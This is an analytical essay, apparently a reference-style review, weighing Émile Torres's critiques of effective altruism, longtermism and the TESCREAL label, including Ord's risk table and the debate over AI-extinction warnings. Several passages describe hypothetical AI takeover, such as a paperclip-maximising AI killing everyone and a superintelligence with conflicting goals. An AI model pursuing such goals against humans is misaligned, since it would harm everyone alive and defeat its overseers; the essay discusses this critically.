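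Much of the September essay is about advice on how EA should grow. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recommended conforming to social norms and avoiding moralising. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises members talking to journalists not to "oversell" EA and to be gracious about people who disagree. Many charities would give their staff similar advice. Torres describes marketing as "manipulation", drawing on an article on the business website Entrepreneur that was not about EA.

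Torres also says the movement's ultimate aim is "maximizing the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists". The phrase comes from a post about whether longtermists should spend their money now or invest it. The writer, who does not speak for the whole movement, suggests that winning people over may be "comparably important" to controlling wealth.

Some early EA marketing publicized unpopular ideas instead of hiding them. MacAskill has written that 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate more) very heavily "as a marketing strategy", partly because the media liked the controversy. He later thought it might have been a mistake to give the idea so much prominence.

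### Ord's one in six

Torres treats Ord's one-in-six estimate as another piece of marketing. Ord, according to Torres, "basically just pulled it out of a hat", and chose odds that were memorable, alarming enough to attract money and not so high as to seem hopeless. In fact *The Precipice* contains a breakdown by risk:

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
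| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If the risks are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each one (0.9 for AI, about 0.967 for engineered pandemics, and so on) gives a chance of about 82 per cent of avoiding them all. That leaves a risk of 18 per cent, or one in 5.6, so the total follows from the individual estimates.

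The estimates that make up the total are still matters of judgement. Ord has explained the figure for AI as a one-in-two chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that we do not survive the transition with our future intact. Neither number is based on past cases, and without AI the total falls below 9 per cent. Ord warns that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Torres is right that nobody measured the total, but wrong to suggest that it has no basis.

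Torres contrasts Ord with the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of human extinction between one in tens of millions and one in tens of billions. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Ord's also covers a permanent collapse short of extinction, but the gap is still enormous and shows how little agreement there is. Torres offers the claim about Ord's motives as an impression ("it seems to me") and cites no statement by Ord to support it. High estimates also predate EA and its money. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

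### Silencing critics

The best evidence for the charge of silencing critics comes from Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp, a political scientist, wrote a paper criticising what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, of which Bostrom's work is the clearest example. Cremer then wrote on the EA Forum that they had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish the paper and whether EA funders would still support them and their institutions.

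According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to prevent publication. Some told the pair privately that people who criticized central figures could lose funding from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder. She found that the best predictor of a hostile review was how closely the reviewer identified with EA. Cremer later took her concerns to MacAskill. She told the New Yorker that he had listened "perfunctorily" and done nothing, and wrote on Twitter that it had felt like "talking to the PR shopfront".

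EA organisations appear to have given no detailed public answer to these allegations, though they did invite criticism in general. In 2022 the EA Forum offered $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques of the movement. But a prize does not help a researcher who fears losing next year's salary, and few other funders supported this kind of work.

Cremer's account is first-hand and specific, and she gave it under her own name while she still had something to lose. It is good evidence that people in the field put pressure on two critics, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy threatened anyone, because the warnings came from scholars predicting how funders would react. Researchers who believe such a prediction may still keep quiet, even if it is false. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists anonymously published a long critique of the movement, and Truthdig quotes their explanation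 that signing it would put their careers and future funding at risk.

Torres's broader claim that EAs "will attempt to censor" unwelcome criticism goes further than this evidence supports. Cremer and Kemp published their paper, and Cremer's complaint appeared on the EA Forum. Torres also quotes David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, as saying that EAs have been "intimidated, silenced, or 'canceled'", but Torres gives no details of the cases Pearce meant.

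Torres and EA members also accuse each other of bad conduct. Torres reports receiving anonymous threats, including one that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps", and says that longtermists habitually dismiss critics as acting in "bad faith". Häggström and others on the EA side have publicly accused Torres of misrepresentation or a lack of charity.

### Errors and guilt by association

The August essay in Salon correctly describes Beckstead as chief executive of the FTX Foundation, a charity, but later calls FTX "a cryptocurrency exchange whose CEO is Nick Beckstead". Bankman-Fried was the exchange's CEO. The mistake became more serious when the exchange collapsed three months later. A copy of the page saved in November 2025 still had no correction.

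Torres also writes that Greaves thinks it might be better to transfer wealth from the poor to the rich, although the alternative she had in mind was reducing the risk of extinction. Torres presents the need to save coal and oil for rebuilding civilisation as MacAskill's reason for not burning them, but the passage quoted in the essay begins with the harm done by a warmer world. The July essay makes a harmless error, writing 117 billion as 177,000,000,000.

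Much of the August essay consists of embarrassing facts about individuals. The economist Robin Hanson, an associate of Bostrom's institute, gets the most space. Torres quotes his suggestion that "it might make sense" to stock refuges with hunter-gatherers who could restart civilisation after a collapse, and calls this his "plan". The essay also includes a shocking remark about the Holocaust, taken from the economist Bryan Caplan's account of a debate with Hanson. Caplan's account directly quotes only the words "the main problem" from Hanson. The connection to longtermism is very remote by the end, where Torres notes that Sam Harris praised MacAskill's book, has promoted Charles Murray's work on race and intelligence, and is friendly with the writer Douglas Murray.

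These facts are more relevant to judgements that outsiders cannot check, such as Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI, than to claims that are true or false whoever makes them. If the people who find Ord's estimate reasonable share training and a social circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. The facts cannot settle whether future people matter or a pandemic could kill everyone. Torres cites a 2020 survey in which 76 per cent of EA members were white and 71 per cent male. A group like that could still be right about the risks, but it has less claim to decide for everyone what a good future would contain. Torres raises this issue at the end of the essay, asking whose future MacAskill has in mind.

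Longtermists had already argued about this in the comments on *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*. One commenter pointed out that preventing extinction would benefit people of every race, and asked critics to name something longtermists had done that harmed a particular group. Another answered that many effective altruists had moved their work and donations away from global poverty. The first replied that this shift doesn't harm the global poor if future people count as much as present ones, a premise Torres disputes.

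## TESCREAL and the claim that AI warnings are not about present humans

In the two pieces that Salon ran in 2023, Torres moved on from longtermism to the wider family of ideas that they and Gebru call TESCREAL. Torres coined the acronym while the pair were drafting a paper about why companies want to build AGI, because listing the same ideologies again and again had made the drafts almost unreadable. The seven letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Besides transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the bundle contains three less familiar ones:

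- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. The philosopher Max More founded it in the late 1980s around values such as perpetual progress and self-transformation, and it has mostly merged into the later movements.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that technology will soon advance too fast for people to follow, perhaps because AI systems begin to improve themselves, and that this "Singularity" can lead to a far better world.
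- Cosmism, in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's modern version, predicts that people will merge with machines, upload their minds to computers and spread through space.

Torres has good evidence that the seven movements share a history. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the term, Torres points out that Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement, founded rationalism and hired Goertzel at his research institute. Goertzel popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he got from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Yudkowsky also started the Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and the summit helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel.

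### Who counts as a TESCREAList

In the June 2023 Salon essay, Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies. Four days later, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, they define one first as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its parts. A person who funds vaccine research for the sake of future generations may accept both EA and longtermism without wanting anyone to live inside a computer. Under the Salon definition, that person is a TESCREAList, but the definition doesn't support Torres's further claim that TESCREALists see our species as a springboard to digital life. For that, Torres relies on what they call "my guess" about what virtually all TESCREALists believe.

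Ozy Brennan's 2024 reply focuses on this weakness, although most of the passages it answers come from Truthdig. Brennan grants that the concept can help outsiders see what people on opposing sides have in common. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay leads to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections before noticing what divides them. But Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the assumptions behind a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. Some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

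In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres answers that they and Gebru never thought the movements were identical. Torres compares the seven movements to places on a wall map, which look distinct from close up but form one cluster from across the room. Torres also proposes a new test, that a TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. By this test, Torres would leave out some effective altruists.

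The new test meets Brennan's objection but leaves Torres with something else to prove. If wanting posthumans is part of the definition, TESCREALists want them by definition, and Torres has to show that the people who warn about AI are TESCREALists. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader who commented on the piece guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and under 20 per cent of tech employees, but neither cites a survey.

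### Three kinds of extinction

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of May 2023 calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Torres argues in Salon that some notable signatories do not mean by "extinction" what most readers would. Torres traces their fear to a "catch-22". TESCREALists believe that we probably need AGI to reach utopia, since it could cure diseases, end scarcity and open up space, but that it may kill everyone first if we build it carelessly.

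Torres then distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever. Final extinction happens if our species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Three cases illustrate the terms. In the first, genetic engineering and brain implants produce an ageless posthuman species within a generation or two, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* eventually die out. In the second, scientists create conscious, intelligent machines, and the human population gradually falls to zero. In the third, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills us all for the atoms in our bodies.

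| Case | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posthumans replace us | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious machines replace us | Yes | No | No |
| A paperclip-making AI kills us | Yes | No | Yes |

The paperclip case is normative extinction because the AI would fill the universe with paperclips and nothing of value. It is not final extinction, because Torres counts the AI as our successor. Machines without inner experience would also bring about normative extinction, however cleverly they behaved.

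The rest of the argument has three premises:

1. TESCREALists use "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any successors with the right attributes.
2. They therefore fear only final and normative extinction, and do not mind the end of our own species if suitable successors remain.
3. TESCREALists are the main force behind the public warnings.

Torres concludes that anyone who values our species as it exists now should read the warnings with caution.

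The premise about the word "humanity" is correct. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Ord says in *The Precipice* that he uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we give rise to.

The second premise is much weaker, because a species can end without anyone killing its members. In the posthuman case, as Torres describes it, nobody has to die early. A person can accept that outcome and still be horrified by the paperclip case, in which 8 billion people die. Ord treats the deaths of everyone now alive as a reason to prevent extinction, apart from the value of the future. Torres does not object to terminal extinction itself, as long as it happens without violence.

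### The quotations about replacement

Torres quotes Ord as writing that preserving humanity for ever as it is now "may also squander our legacy", and that reaching our full potential would probably transform us into something else. Ord is discussing how people might change, and in the quoted lines he does not call for those who would rather stay as they are to disappear. Bostrom writes that the "permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human biology may be an existential catastrophe. Torres restates this as the view that failing to create posthumans would be an enormous moral tragedy. In doing so, Torres drops the "may" and confuses ruling out such a transformation for ever with not carrying it out.

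A 2017 paper by the philosopher Derek Shiller is better evidence. He offers a "speculative argument" that we should "engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. Terminal extinction is the goal here, but his starting principle applies only to improvements that come "at a comparatively small cost to ourselves", which rules out a massacre.

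Torres puts words in quotation marks as those of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, but they are the physicist Max Tegmark's summary, in *Life 3.0* (2017), of what Page said while arguing with Musk at a party. The summary may be accurate, but Salon's readers would have thought they were reading Page. Page's views also fit badly with Torres's larger claim, since he complained that "AI paranoia" might delay a digital utopia and, according to Tegmark, accused Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Torres quotes as "cheerfully" expecting the human race to be in its last century, was not warning about AI either. Page and Moravec are the essay's clearest enthusiasts for replacing humans, so they are poor evidence about the people who signed the warning.

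Torres also quotes MacAskill on AI that could replace human workers, and cites OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Losing a job to a machine is serious, but it is not extinction in any sense Torres gives the word.

### Who gives the warnings

Torres says that many, but not all, of the notable signatories are TESCREALists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, fits the description well. In 2018 he signed up with Nectome, a company that wants to preserve brains so that someone can later upload the minds in them. But his interest in uploading suggests that he would like to go on living, not that he would accept being killed by an AI. The several hundred signatories also included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, none of them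 known for wanting a posthuman future.

According to Torres, at least 90 per cent of the Center's funding came from the TESCREAL community. Torres gives no breakdown, but the known gifts make the figure plausible. Open Philanthropy granted the Center $5.16 million in November 2022, and FTX had given it about $6.5 million earlier that year. Those gifts help explain how the Center could organise a statement, but they aren't evidence of what McKibben or Robock meant by "extinction" when they signed it.

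Other critics attacked the statement without guessing at what its signatories secretly meant. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published a day later, argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who use it to gather wealth and power, that the industry leaders who signed were in the best position to do that, and that the regulation they proposed would strengthen their hold. This objection is better because it doesn't depend on what Altman thinks about digital posthumans.

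Neither of Torres's 2023 pieces in Salon names Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. The June essay uses his famous line that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else, but does not credit him. Torres instead names Bostrom, as the author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and signatories such as Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

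Torres criticised Yudkowsky in Truthdig. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to enforce a ban on advanced AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to form a viable breeding population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing an international treaty, that nuclear powers have always had to weigh such risks, and that the moratorium on AI research Torres supports would also need enforcement. That is a fair defence of the policy, but it does not address the remark about the stars, in which Yudkowsky values the survivors partly for what their descendants might achieve.

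Another remark supports Torres more directly. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* quotes Yudkowsky as saying on a podcast that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get godlike beings who care about each other and enjoy life. This is strong evidence that one leading figure ranks good successors above our species. But the choice is hypothetical, and he does not think AI companies are offering it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. That argument can frighten a reader who has never wanted posthuman descendants. In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky also described a mother who grieved when her daughter lost a first tooth, because she did not expect the child to grow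 up.

Some people openly welcome humans being replaced by AI, and they have become easier to find since 2023. Torres cites Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to become a "worthy successor" with values of its own, and Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist, who does not mind if conscious AI takes our place. In 2025 Thiel hesitated when a *New York Times* interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) presents this worldview as common among the industry's leaders. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of an article on the subject, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says, however, that the believers are few but hold very influential positions.

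Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Verdon "identical twins", except that Yudkowsky wants AI to share our values so that it lets people like him survive. That difference matters enormously to anyone alive today.

### Bielskyte on utopias

In the July 2023 Salon interview, Bielskyte argues that nearly all utopias leave out marginalised people. In many imagined futures nobody is disabled or queer, and she asks whether someone got rid of these people. She cites Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as states that killed in the name of a perfect society. She proposes designing the future with the people most at risk of harm in leading roles, because including one token member of a group can make exploitation look respectable. Her example is a cryptocurrency advertisement by Spike Lee that used Black and queer artists to sell a product she thinks harmed their communities.

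Her claim is too broad as a description of fiction. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Musk admires, depict a socialist utopia whose citizens change sex freely. But medicine in the Culture can repair almost any body, so the novels do not settle her question about disability. She also does not distinguish between a cure that people choose and a policy of preventing disabled people from being born, which are very different.

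Bielskyte's disagreement with Torres about sincerity applies to the June essay as well as to Musk. She accepts that there are some true believers, but thinks that talk of AGI mainly diverts attention from biased systems, the taking of people's data and who profits. She suggests that men like Thiel understand dystopian stories perfectly well and use them as "product roadmaps". If she is right, a technology executive who signs a warning about extinction may be advertising how powerful his product is, and Torres's analysis of what he means by "humanity" is irrelevant.

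Executives' public statements do not settle whether warnings about AI are a marketing strategy. The EA Forum post *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had as much to gain from hype, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. His statement is evidence against an industry-wide marketing strategy, but not against one limited to the companies whose selling point is AGI.

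### Other replies, and the developed theory

Brennan also defends the movements' habit of discussing repugnant thought experiments, which moral philosophers do all the time. Unlike moral philosophers, rationalists and effective altruists act on some of their conclusions, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. Most of them "get off the crazy train" before an argument leads to atrocity, but nobody can give a principled reason for stopping at a particular point. Brennan also agrees that people who did not grow up on science fiction should have more say in what the future looks like.

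The sharpest part of Brennan's reply concerns Torres's 2021 call for us "to slow down or completely halt" technological innovation. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and people who depend on ventilators. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only especially dangerous technologies, but argues mostly against the harsher reading. The question is a good one for somebody who wants to halt all innovation, but it does not apply to a moratorium on AGI. Brennan also does not discuss the three kinds of extinction, and so does not answer the Salon essay's central argument.

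James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh criticized the acronym from the left in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argued that critics had grouped together philosophies with incompatible principles and blamed the result on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They wanted a left-wing futurism that would correct these philosophies' flaws but keep their hope of liberation. They continued the argument in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), discussing the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

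Their view has some historical support. The British scientist J. D. Bernal, a communist, imagined space colonies and brains in mechanical bodies in 1929, and Hughes's own *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) argued that governments should make enhancement safe and available to everyone. Torres describes the core of TESCREAL as a libertarian form of transhumanism, but under Torres's newest test, a socialist who wants posthumans would also belong.

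Torres calls the charge of conspiracy "risible", because TESCREAL describes where Silicon Valley's ideas came from and most of the evidence is public. They add that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before any full statement of the theory existed and relied on a few social media posts. Torres is right that "conspiracy" is the wrong word for friendships, mailing lists and grants that are out in the open. But a shared ancestry proves little about whether an idea is true. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, another post on the EA Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their language about secular religion to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

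The fullest statement of the theory is the paper that Gebru and Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), who summarized it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalism about the movement's money, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the seven ideologies share origins and many members, expect either utopia or apocalypse, carry over discriminatory attitudes from eugenics, and have enormous influence through wealthy backers. They accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these ideologies, and that people working on AGI may not see how close they are to them.

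The paper's most practical argument is about safety testing and does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product on the tasks it is meant to do. A system meant to do everything has no defined set of tasks, so nobody can design tests to establish which uses are safe. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols for each. People who fear extinction from AGI could accept that recommendation without changing their other views.

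The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder, and has challenged him to explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. Part of the explanation predates the TESCREAL bundle. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits. The ideologies help explain why the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI pursued AGI when few others took it seriously, but explain less about why the largest companies later joined in.

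### What follows for policy

An AI takeover that kills everyone is a catastrophe under either definition of extinction, so people who want to protect *Homo sapiens* and people who hope for conscious successors have the same reason to prevent it. The June essay gives no grounds for thinking such a takeover less likely. The public has the ordinary meaning of extinction in mind. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres cites a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race.

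The two groups disagree about what should happen if the danger passes. Yudkowsky wants to halt work on superintelligence until researchers know how to give it our values, and then to build it. Torres might never lift the moratorium. How a proposed ban would end therefore matters to anyone persuaded by the Salon essay. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The scientific condition alone would permit a carefully managed transition to digital successors, but requiring public support would let people now alive refuse it.
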